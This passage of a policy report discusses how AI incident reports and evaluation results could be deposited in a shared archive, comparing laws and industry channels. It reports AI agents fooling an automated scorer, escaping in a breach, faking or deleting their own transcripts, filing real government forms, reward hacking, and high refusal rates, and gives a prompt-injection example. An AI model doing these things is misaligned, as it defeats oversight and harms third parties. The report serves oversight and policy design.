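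The main difference is that New York sets a shorter deadline, 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as in California. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports, may pass them to other government bodies, and from 2028 will publish a yearly summary. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones, according to a restatement of the act by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. Developers still don't have to report events that fall outside the definition of an incident.

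Matias and Zhang criticise the RAISE Act on different grounds, arguing that a threshold based on training compute misses the risks from AI agents, which depend more on how much autonomy an agent has, where it runs and what tools it can use. Many people also run open-weight models on their own computers, where the original developer cannot observe an incident. An archive that took deposits only from frontier developers would have the same gaps, though it would at least include the companies with the most capable models.

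Changing the laws has some support, including from a company they regulate. OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after the Hugging Face breach (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

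### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and to report them without undue delay to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as some medical and hiring tools. The European Commission (2025) states in draft guidance that it wants this reporting to match the OECD's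 framework wherever possible.

The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) fills in the details for general-purpose models. Providers can follow it or show in another way that they comply with the Act. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", including before release. The deadline for a first report ranges from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for most other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Signatories must then send updates at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

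The EU therefore asks for much more than California, and sooner. Monthly follow-up reports would produce something close to a case history, while California receives a short statement that the developer may amend. The Commission has also been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission has published a template for the reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*, so deposits in Europe may come to share a format.

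GovAI points out that once an incident is reported, the EU does not require an outside investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons across the industry. The Act also requires officials to keep trade secrets and other business information confidential. Arnold and Llerena note that Article 78 lets the Commission and member states share confidential information with foreign authorities under confidentiality agreements. That could get European reports to officials in Washington or London, but not to rival developers.

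### Federal guidance and the White House process

In October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force named after the administration's preferred term for advanced AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. There was no procedure for doing so yet. At its first formal meeting a few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, to design a reporting process. Hoefer describes the intended scope as broad, covering breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's safeguards).

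The day after that meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued federal guidance on incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, the last three of which are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It covers uninstructed actions that break an operator's limits, even if no outsider is affected, and near misses. The Hugging Face breach and the visa applications would both seem to qualify.

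The guidance could still be useful to an archive because it addresses the evidence behind a report. According to Hoefer, it calls for developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what their agents did, keep tamper-resistant logs and write an analysis of the causes. A developer that followed it would already have most of the records needed for a good deposit. It is less clear who else would see those records. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin about a workshop with more than 400 participants, still listed the sharing of incident information among the areas for future work.

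### Public databases and exchanges between companies

Two public collections do not depend on developers to send them anything. The AI Incident Database, which the Partnership on AI helped to establish, accepts submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news coverage. It contains more than 2,000 reports, often several about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that automatically gathers incidents from the news. The OECD has also published a common reporting framework that governments can use to make their records comparable.

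Anyone, including competitors, can read these collections, so they come closest to the free-exchange rule of 1957. They can be this open because most of their material was already public. The AI Incident Database records tangible harm from deployed systems and leaves out near misses. It would have had nothing on the Medicare breach in July or August, when even the Australian government did not know about it. These databases could give a new archive an index, but few of the underlying records.

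By contrast, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to tell one another about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to access or manipulate models without authorisation, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the agreement is limited to national security and public safety, and the details of how it is implemented and used are unclear. The Forum's own *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues that managing these risks depends on getting timely information to the right people.

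The agreement shows that direct competitors are willing to promise each other sensitive information, at least about threats they have in common, but not how much they send. The World Data Centers published catalogues and counted what they received, so historians can tell that Moscow received less than it hoped for. Outsiders have no such count for the Forum. Companies may also find it easier to share an exploitable flaw than an account of their own mistakes, and the three categories do not clearly cover an ordinary incident like the visa applications.

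Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a new body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on it with the other two. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), the idea came from a July proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry-funded organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. The idea is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

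Most of the other details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. They had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. The reports do not specify the body's enforcement powers or whether members would see one another's incident reports.

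Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, criticized the plan, accusing the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objected to who writes the rules and who gets to take part. CSAGI avoided this problem by opening its data to scientists in countries that had contributed nothing, but a body run by three companies could easily restrict its records to members.

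### What GovAI would change

The GovAI brief makes seven recommendations to policymakers. Two would extend the reporting laws to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A third would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events. The brief also recommends that governments require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the agent behind it, specify what data developers must preserve, and test safe harbour arrangements to encourage early and candid reports. Finally, it recommends requiring developers to plan how to fix a failure, checking that they carry out the plan, and sharing the lessons with the rest of the industry.

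The recommendation on internal use has a partial precedent in California, where the reporting form already includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The greater obstacle there is the threshold of harm. The duty to preserve data would probably help an archive most, because a developer can file a report late but cannot recover a deleted transcript. The call to share lessons does not extend to the records themselves. A rival could use a lesson to fix a known weakness, but it would need the underlying record to check whether the investigators had identified the right cause.

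### Evaluation results

Evaluation results are easier to find than incident reports, mostly because developers publish them when they release a model. They usually appear in a system card, which describes the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. California now requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, before or when they release a new frontier model. Developers may include this information in a system card, and may redact trade secrets and security details if they keep the full version for five years.

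The rule requires only summaries, so a reader may not get the test conditions needed to compare models. When the legislature passed SB 53, it found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient". The rule also applies only when a developer makes a model available to others. For models that stay inside the company, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their risk assessments every three months. New York will have a similar arrangement. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model, so the public may be unable to see some of the most useful results.

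In the EU, signatories to the code of practice send the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market, and publish a summarised version where necessary. They also commit to keeping earlier versions of a model's basic documentation for 10 years after release, which is among the few existing obligations to keep such records. CSAGI, by contrast, asked the World Data Centers to serve scientists indefinitely.

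Government institutes and private evaluators produce results that do not rely on the developer's account. After its July test, the UK AI Security Institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The model attacked no less often, although when asked separately it often described attacking as harmful. In the original test, the model had internet access and its safeguards against hacking were off. A reader who did not know this could mistake the result for the behavior of the public version.

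METR, a private nonprofit evaluator, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, as Arnold and Llerena recount. Johnson reports criticism that Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a small group of little-known organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, instead of more established security firms. The October guidance encourages developers to work with independent auditors. METR's president told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is so much data to go through. Independent auditors would face the same problem, as would an archive that accepted every transcript.

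The clearest example of rivals exchanging evaluation results came in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Each company relaxed some external safeguards on its models so that the other's tests could work. Both published their results that August under the title *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*. Anthropic judged OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to be as well aligned as its own models or better, but found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's, and that they declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in tests of factual accuracy.

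Each company thus let a competitor publish unflattering results about its products. This went further than the Soviet and American satellite programmes did, and it suggests that commercial rivalry does not rule out an exchange. But the companies exchanged access to models already on sale, a smaller concession than handing over internal test records or transcripts. With only two parties, each could also easily see that it was getting something in return.

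### The channels compared

| Channel | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Who can read it | What other developers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers must; the public may | Death, injury or very large damage; some deception by a model | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | State officials, and federal officials if the state passes it on | Only what appears in a yearly summary, from 2027 |
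| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers must; the public may | Same definition as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | A state office and other government bodies | Only what appears in a yearly summary, from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk must | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the code, then regular updates | AI Office and national authorities | No routine sharing |
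| US guidance of October 2026 | Developers may | Control incidents and near misses | None that is binding | NIST, NSA and CISA | Whatever the developer makes public |
| White House process | Developers, according to the task force | Breaches, hacks and other incidents | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Not settled |
| AI Incident Database and OECD monitor | Anyone may submit to the database; the monitor gathers news | Mostly harm that has reached the news | None | Everyone | Mostly what was already public |
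| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies, by agreement | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | None published | Members | Potentially a good deal, but the volume is unknown |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| Voluntary announcements | Developers, victims and testers | Their own choice | None | Everyone | As much as the announcement contains |
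| System cards under SB 53 | Large frontier developers must | Release of a new or substantially changed model | At or before release | Everyone | Summaries of risk assessments |
| EU Model Reports | Signatories to the code | Placing a model on the market | Before release | AI Office | A published summary, where necessary |
| Institutes and independent evaluators | The tester | A completed test | None | Everyone, for the published part | Results, with varying detail on conditions |
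| OpenAI and Anthropic exchange, 2025 | Each company, on the other's models | Mutual agreement | None | Everyone, for the published findings | Strengths and weaknesses of the models tested |

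## Deciding what a deposited record must contain

### Basic data and finished products

The IGY's planners made exchange with an adversary acceptable by separating "basic data" from "final products". According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, basic data were elementary units of information that supposedly had no value without context, so a country could hand them over. Final products, such as reports, could stay classified. For example, an hourly reading of the magnetic field would be basic data, and a navy's study of how magnetic storms disrupt its radios would be a final product.

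The distinction was partly a negotiating device, since the readings clearly gained value once someone combined them. Its drawback was that extracting useful information from so much raw material was very difficult, and most IGY data went unused at the time.

In AI records, the raw data is usually more sensitive than the report. A company can describe an incident in a paragraph without revealing anything a competitor could copy. A transcript includes the surrounding context, so it could expose the design of a confidential test or an unfixed security flaw. Developers therefore have good reason to release the report and withhold the raw data, which is the opposite of the IGY arrangement.

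But a summary cannot replace the transcripts, as the Hugging Face breach shows. The first explanation was that OpenAI's agents were trying to get the answers to their test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood then spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Another developer would need to know this, because hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive.

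Even these investigators did not get every transcript at first. They noted this in their second report, and OpenAI invited them back to study a fuller set. Depositors should therefore state which transcripts they included, how they chose them and what they removed. METR opens its own report with a statement about OpenAI's redactions.

Part of the IGY distinction still applies. The outcome and date of each test attempt, and the version of the testing software, reveal little by themselves. An archive could ask every depositor for these and handle transcripts under a separate access rule.

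### Two definitions of an incident

In their October 2026 guidance, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" (SI means "super intelligence") as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These can be explicit or implicit, as long as they serve to define the task or keep humans in charge. The guidance separately defines near misses, which only risked becoming such an incident.

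"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Suppose an agent obeys the text "transfer $500 to this account", which a thief has hidden on a web page. Under the guidance, this trick, known as a prompt injection, would not count as the primary cause of a control incident. If the agent transferred the money without any such prompting, the event could qualify. An event can be both a control incident, where the AI system is the source, and a cybersecurity incident, where the computer system is the target.

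OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It defines an "AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

Each definition misses cases that the other includes. A hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants while doing exactly what its operator asked causes an incident under the OECD's definition, but not a control incident. The visa forms that Anthropic's model submitted look like a control incident, but they did no obvious harm, so the OECD would probably count them only as a hazard. An archive meant to hold both kinds of case should accept any event that meets either definition and have the depositor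 mark which one it meets.

### The minimum incident record

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* lists 29 criteria for an incident report, seven of them mandatory. The OECD chose these from 88 possible criteria, drawn partly from the AI Incident Database and its own portal on product recalls. In *AI Incidents*, a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Dixon and Frase (2025) propose standard components for mandatory reports. These components could also guide voluntary and citizen reports.

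Existing databases are less consistent. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) finds that some hold only high-level descriptions, without the detail needed for thorough analysis. An archive that developers would use to prevent repeat failures seems to need at least nine fields. The table shows these fields for the visa forms, filled in from the accounts by Hoefer, IANS (*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026) and EconoTimes (*Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

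| Field | What the coverage reports | What it leaves blank |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | A Claude model, apparently not Haiku 4.5, which sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police | The model's name and version |
| Setting | A test with access to the live internet | The other tools available, and the number of runs |
| Instructions | Fill out a practice copy of a government form | The exact wording, and any ban on using real sites |
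| Actions | The copy failed to load. The model found the real form and filed 20 incomplete applications, one in May and 19 in August | The individual steps, and what the model entered in the forms |
| Detection | Anthropic found the pattern when it reviewed transcripts | The date, and whether any automatic monitor raised an alarm |
| Harm | The State Department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised | Any staff time the department spent on them |
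| Cause | The practice copy failed while the model could reach the live site | Why the model went on to the real form, and why most filings came in August |
| Repair | Anthropic switched off some live web access and added oversight | Whether a repeat of the test confirmed that the changes work |
| Retained evidence | Transcripts existed at the time of the review | Which transcripts and network logs Anthropic still has, and for how long it will keep them |

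Anthropic's own report may fill some of these gaps in the news coverage. The most important omission is the instructions the model was given. If nobody had told it to stay off real government sites, a clearer instruction might prevent a repeat. If the instructions contained a ban and the model ignored it, a developer would need to block the connection. Either way, the event would probably be a control incident, because the definition includes implicit limits.

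The number of runs matters nearly as much. Twenty filings would suggest a very strong tendency if the practice copy had failed 20 times, but a weak one if it had failed 10,000 times. Readers cannot tell which is the case if an incident report leaves out the uneventful runs.

The detection field needs separate dates for when an incident happened, when the developer found it and when the developer reported it. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip in early October, soon after Anthropic found it. They criticised the delay of roughly two months, nearly all of which passed before Anthropic noticed the tip. If a record gave only the date of the report, readers could not tell slow detection from a company withholding its findings.

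Developers sometimes omit details because others ask them to. IANS reports that Anthropic left certain government bodies unnamed at the affected parties' request. The record should give the reason for such an omission, or readers may assume that the developer was protecting itself.

Lawmakers have already had trouble finding out what evidence exists. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic about an earlier incident, Rep. Greg Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. According to the letter, Anthropic did not address the question when lawmakers first asked it in August. A mandatory field for network logs would at least have shown whether any were collected.

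Network logs are worth keeping because an agent might tamper with its own transcript. METR found that agents at OpenAI had researched how to edit or delete their transcripts and had developed working techniques for faking records of their tool use. If a transcript shows no contact with an outside website but an independent log does, an investigator can see that something is wrong.

### Why cheating rates cannot be pooled

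An evaluation result looks easier to record because it is often a single number. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its safety tests, including one for reward hacking, or satisfying a task's checks while violating its purpose. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

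*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios took place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The confidence interval around such a rate, a range of plausible values for the true rate, can be wide: for Opus 5.5 it ran from 1.2% to 7.8%. Opus 5.5 almost certainly cheats less than Gemini 3.8 Flash on these tasks, but it is much less certain that it cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon.

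Suppose an archive listed Gray Swan's cheating rates in the same column as those of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of Gray Swan's runs. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of AISI's, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The two models would appear equally honest, but the rates aren't comparable because the tests differed. Gray Swan used ordinary tasks, while AISI used hacking exercises in which a model searches for a hidden "flag" within set limits. AISI also counted as cheating any shortcut outside the task's scope or against its rules, and ran each model 475 times.

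Even with one definition of cheating, the instructions given to models can change the measured rate several-fold. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The cheating rate was 33.0% with the basic instructions and 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Four models cheated more under some of the added warnings. Cheating also inflated the scores. With the basic instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

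The wording of the task has a similar effect. *EvilGenie* (2025) is a set of coding problems for measuring reward hacking. In some, the tests accept only one of several reasonable answers or contradict the problem. Models cheated much more often on these. An honest solution may fail such a test, so a high cheating rate could partly reflect a badly written task.

What an agent can see also affects how often it cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The cheating rate for agents working alone is therefore a poor guide to how often the same model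 cheats in a team.

The number of attempts can change the reported rate even if the model's behaviour stays the same. If a model cheats in 4.1% of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it cheats at least once in five is 1 − 0.959⁵, or about 19%. A tester could report either figure as the cheating rate. The computing budget can also affect the rate, because a model that runs out of time may never reach the point where cheating is possible. Safeguards can affect it by blocking the forbidden action.

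Grading is another source of differences. AISI found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating when asked, and said it was wrong less than half the time, so a test that relied on self-reports would undercount cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that human inspectors and AI judges can also be unreliable. Efroni therefore planted known opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that software could detect when a model took one.

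To compare Gray Swan's rates with another tester's, a reader would need the definition of cheating, the model versions, the instructions and tools, the limits on time and computing, the safeguards, the grading method, the results for each scenario and the number of runs. Five runs of each of 25 scenarios would make 125, but no whole number of runs out of 125 gives 4.1%, so some scenarios must have had a different number. Gray Swan publishes data for each model and environment, which provides some of this information.

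Reproducing the rates would also require the tasks, which Gray Swan keeps private so they stay out of training data. Efroni released all the environments and transcripts, which lets anyone check the work but also lets developers train on it. An archive could hold private tasks for later checking. It should also record who paid for each test, since Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

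### A shared format for evaluation results

The most developed format for this kind of information is Every Eval Ever, a schema, or standard set of fields. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) designed it with feedback from about 150 researchers and practitioners. By May 2026 its public database held more than 200,000 results that originally came in 31 formats.

For example, different testers reported scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for an older model, LLaMA 65B, on the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU. The testers had used different harnesses, the software that gives a model its questions and scores the answers. The database keeps both results and records the difference in method.

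Each record has five blocks that describe one evaluation run. The last column of the table shows how Gray Swan's result for GPT-6.2 Astra might fit into them.

| Block | Main fields | Purpose | Entry for GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the test; whether they are the developer or an independent party; whether the result comes from a run or a document | Shows who had an interest in the score | Gray Swan, independent party |
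| Model | Developer and model name; the service or software used to run it | The same model can behave differently on different services | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra; access route needed |
| Configuration | Temperature (how much randomness the model uses), number of samples, stopping rules | These settings can change a score substantially | Needed from Gray Swan |
| Results | Score, range, uncertainty, and whether higher or lower is better | Stops a reader from mistaking a bad score for a good one | 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1; lower is better |
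| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, answers, scores and tool calls | Allows others to regrade the test | Transcripts, which would reveal private tasks |

A record from the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows the format in use. It reports that Arcadia Impact, an independent tester, ran the model Grok-2 on GAIA, a test for AI assistants, using version 0.3.87 of the Inspect AI harness. The accuracy was 0.03846, or one in 26. That score could rest on a single correct answer, so a reader would want the results for individual questions before drawing any conclusion.

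The schema would need some additions for safety tests. None of the five blocks has an obvious place to record whether a model's safeguards were on. Depositors could put this in the schema's field for additional details, but they might describe it in incompatible ways. A separate field with a few fixed options would be better.

### How strict the format should be

A short form is enough when one organisation controls the rest of the evaluation. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Result Format* requires only a problem number and a score for each entry, because it is meant for comparing runs of the same problems. Competing developers use different harnesses, instructions and graders, so a reader could learn little from two such files about which company's model did better. This is the main argument for a strict format, and the evidence on cheating rates supports it.

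Loosely defined fields also cause problems inside a shared format. In the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary* of an early version of the schema, one reviewer wanted less flexibility in how records specify their version. Another asked whether two tests of the same model with different settings would get the same identifier, and each run now gets a unique one.

Yet Batzner and colleagues chose to require very few fields, because a complete standard would have excluded many existing results. They also wrote converters that turn the output of three common harnesses into the shared format. Software then checks each submission for missing fields and errors. A developer that already uses one of these harnesses could deposit a detailed result with little extra effort.

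Incident reports are harder to automate. Engineers often have to reconstruct what happened while they are trying to stop it from happening again, and lawyers will probably want to read every field. A long mandatory form could lead a developer to report late or to decide that a borderline event does not qualify. The OECD's seven mandatory criteria look sensible from this point of view, although a developer trying to prevent a similar failure would need more information.

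The best compromise is probably to require all nine incident fields but accept "unknown", "not recorded" or "withheld" as an answer. The same options would work for the conditions of an evaluation. A depositor could then file quickly, and readers could tell a developer that never kept network logs from one that would not share them. These options should not weaken the duty to preserve evidence, which should have no exceptions of this kind.

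First reports will contain mistakes, so the archive also needs a rule for corrections. Every Eval Ever publishes corrections separately and never alters a record after accepting it. For incidents, the same rule would preserve what the developer believed at each stage, which would help explain why a failure took so long to understand. That history would be just as useful to a plaintiff trying to prove what the developer knew and when, so a developer that expects a lawsuit may put very little in its first report.

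## Getting competing developers to deposit

The main objection to using the World Data Centers as a model for AI records is that the exchange may have worked because of what the IGY stations measured, which no archive rule can reproduce. The stations all measured the same planet, and the Americans had no other way to get a magnetic reading from Siberia. An AI developer can manage without a rival's incident reports by testing its own models. Incident reports also embarrass the developer that deposits them, which magnetic readings did not do to the countries that shared them.

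The objection is right about embarrassment but weaker on coverage, because the worst failures are rare and one developer sees few of them. Suppose one incident in 50 involves a particular dangerous failure. In a given year, a developer with ten incidents has about an 18% chance of seeing that failure. If it could also read the reports of four similar developers, the chance would be about 64%.

Aviation has a well-known case of a company that needed to know about a competitor's near miss. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's pilots.

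Both crews were flying the same procedure, so the lesson would have transferred easily. AI developers' models and safeguards differ, so some reports would be of little use to a rival. But several companies found escapes of their own after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which suggests they share many weaknesses.

### Reasons to withhold

Some incidents probably damage a company's reputation much more than others. Campbell, Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2003) found in *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* that American companies' share prices fell significantly after news that someone had gained access to confidential data, but did not react significantly to news of other breaches. If AI incidents are similar, a developer could deposit most of its reports with little harm to its reputation but would strongly resist depositing a few. Share prices will also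 matter more to AI companies soon. Hoefer's article notes that Anthropic filed for a public offering in October 2026.

Lawsuits are a more direct threat, and Hoefer points out that regulators and prosecutors could also use a candid report against a developer. American courts exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to fix the problem. Many courts do not extend this protection to the investigation that led to the repair. A plaintiff therefore could not use a developer's new safeguard to prove negligence, but might be able to use the developer's explanation of why it was needed.

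A deposit could also reveal that the developer should have reported the incident to a regulator and didn't, or did so late. This problem is worse when the archive defines an incident more broadly than the law does, because the developer's lawyers must then decide for every deposit whether the law also requires a report.

Trade secrets are easier to handle than antitrust law. A company that shares a secret without requiring confidentiality can lose legal protection for it, but a contract with the archive could require confidentiality, and the company could remove details that readers don't need. Contracts help less with antitrust law, which may treat an agreement between competitors as an offence in itself.

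### Antitrust

American law does not forbid competitors from exchanging information. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing how much a practice harms competition against how much it helps. They treat only a few practices, such as price-fixing, as illegal in themselves. But private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers may advise against an exchange that is probably legal.

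There is some evidence that this happens in AI. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns to explain why companies don't cooperate more. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified about distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's. He said the Forum's members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. The article's two authors had developed a legislative proposal on the subject and support the bill that followed, so they have an interest in presenting antitrust as a major obstacle. They also acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries may limit cooperation.

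Companies have had less official guidance on collaborating with competitors since the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines in late 2024. According to ProMarket, the agencies opened an inquiry in February 2026 into what should replace them. Companies can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but getting one often takes months. Perceived risk alone can deter cautious companies, according to an analysis in Lawfare.

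The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) similarly argues in comments to regulators that most of the harm from antitrust concerns is in collaborations that never begin. One suggested example is the 2025 exchange of safety tests between OpenAI and Anthropic, which left out unreleased models. Antitrust concerns may have been the reason, but a simpler explanation is that neither company wanted to show its next product to a rival.

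The risk became more concrete in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. He suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with the proposals the same day (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Six days later, four paying subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the essay and the responses to it amounted to an illegal agreement, and that slower progress would make their subscriptions less valuable. They do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation (Associated Press, *Lawsuit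 claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

OpenAI sees less need for a waiver than Anthropic does. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not have to wait for one before starting work. In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the same of its safety talks with Anthropic and Google and cited the airlines as a precedent. Both spoke before the suit.

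Most antitrust experts seem closer to OpenAI's position. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) summarises the views of a panel of unnamed experts on whether companies that agree to slow or coordinate new releases need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, and the most common view was that guidance from the agencies would help. One warned of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the law allows agencies to excuse harm to competition because of benefits such as safety.

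Both the suit and the Chamber's question concern agreements to slow down. An incident archive would be easier to defend, because a developer that reports a past failure makes no commitment about future releases. The archive would still need to exclude prices, costs and release plans, which could help competitors coordinate. With those exclusions, antitrust seems a better reason to get the agencies' opinion before opening the archive than for a developer to withhold reports indefinitely.

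### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have ten incidents a year, and that each report a developer reads from another saves it $0.3 million by helping it avoid a similar failure. If anyone can read the archive without depositing, a developer that deposits bears the cost of disclosure, and only its rivals benefit. Each developer therefore does best to read everything and deposit nothing, and if all five do so, the archive is empty.

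Now suppose that a developer must deposit all ten of its reports in order to read the others. It can then read 40 reports, which save it $12 million. Depositing pays only if disclosure costs less than $12 million in total, or $1.2 million a report. At $2 million a report, the developer would lose $8 million by joining. If a safe harbour (legal protection for those who report in good faith) cut the cost to $0.5 million a report, the developer would gain $7 million.

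In general, with *n* similar developers and a saving of *b* per report, depositing pays if the cost per report is below (*n* − 1) × *b*. The number of incidents cancels out because it raises costs and benefits in the same proportion. The limit rises with the number of developers. It would be $0.3 million with two and $2.7 million with ten, enough to make even the $2 million reports worthwhile. The IGY had a great advantage here because it had more than sixty national committees.

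The rule has a weakness. Suppose the average cost is still $0.5 million, but two of a developer's reports cost $0.1 million each and the other eight cost $0.6 million each. The developer could deposit the two cheap ones and claim that it had no other incidents.

| Situation | Reports read | Savings | Cost of own deposits | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
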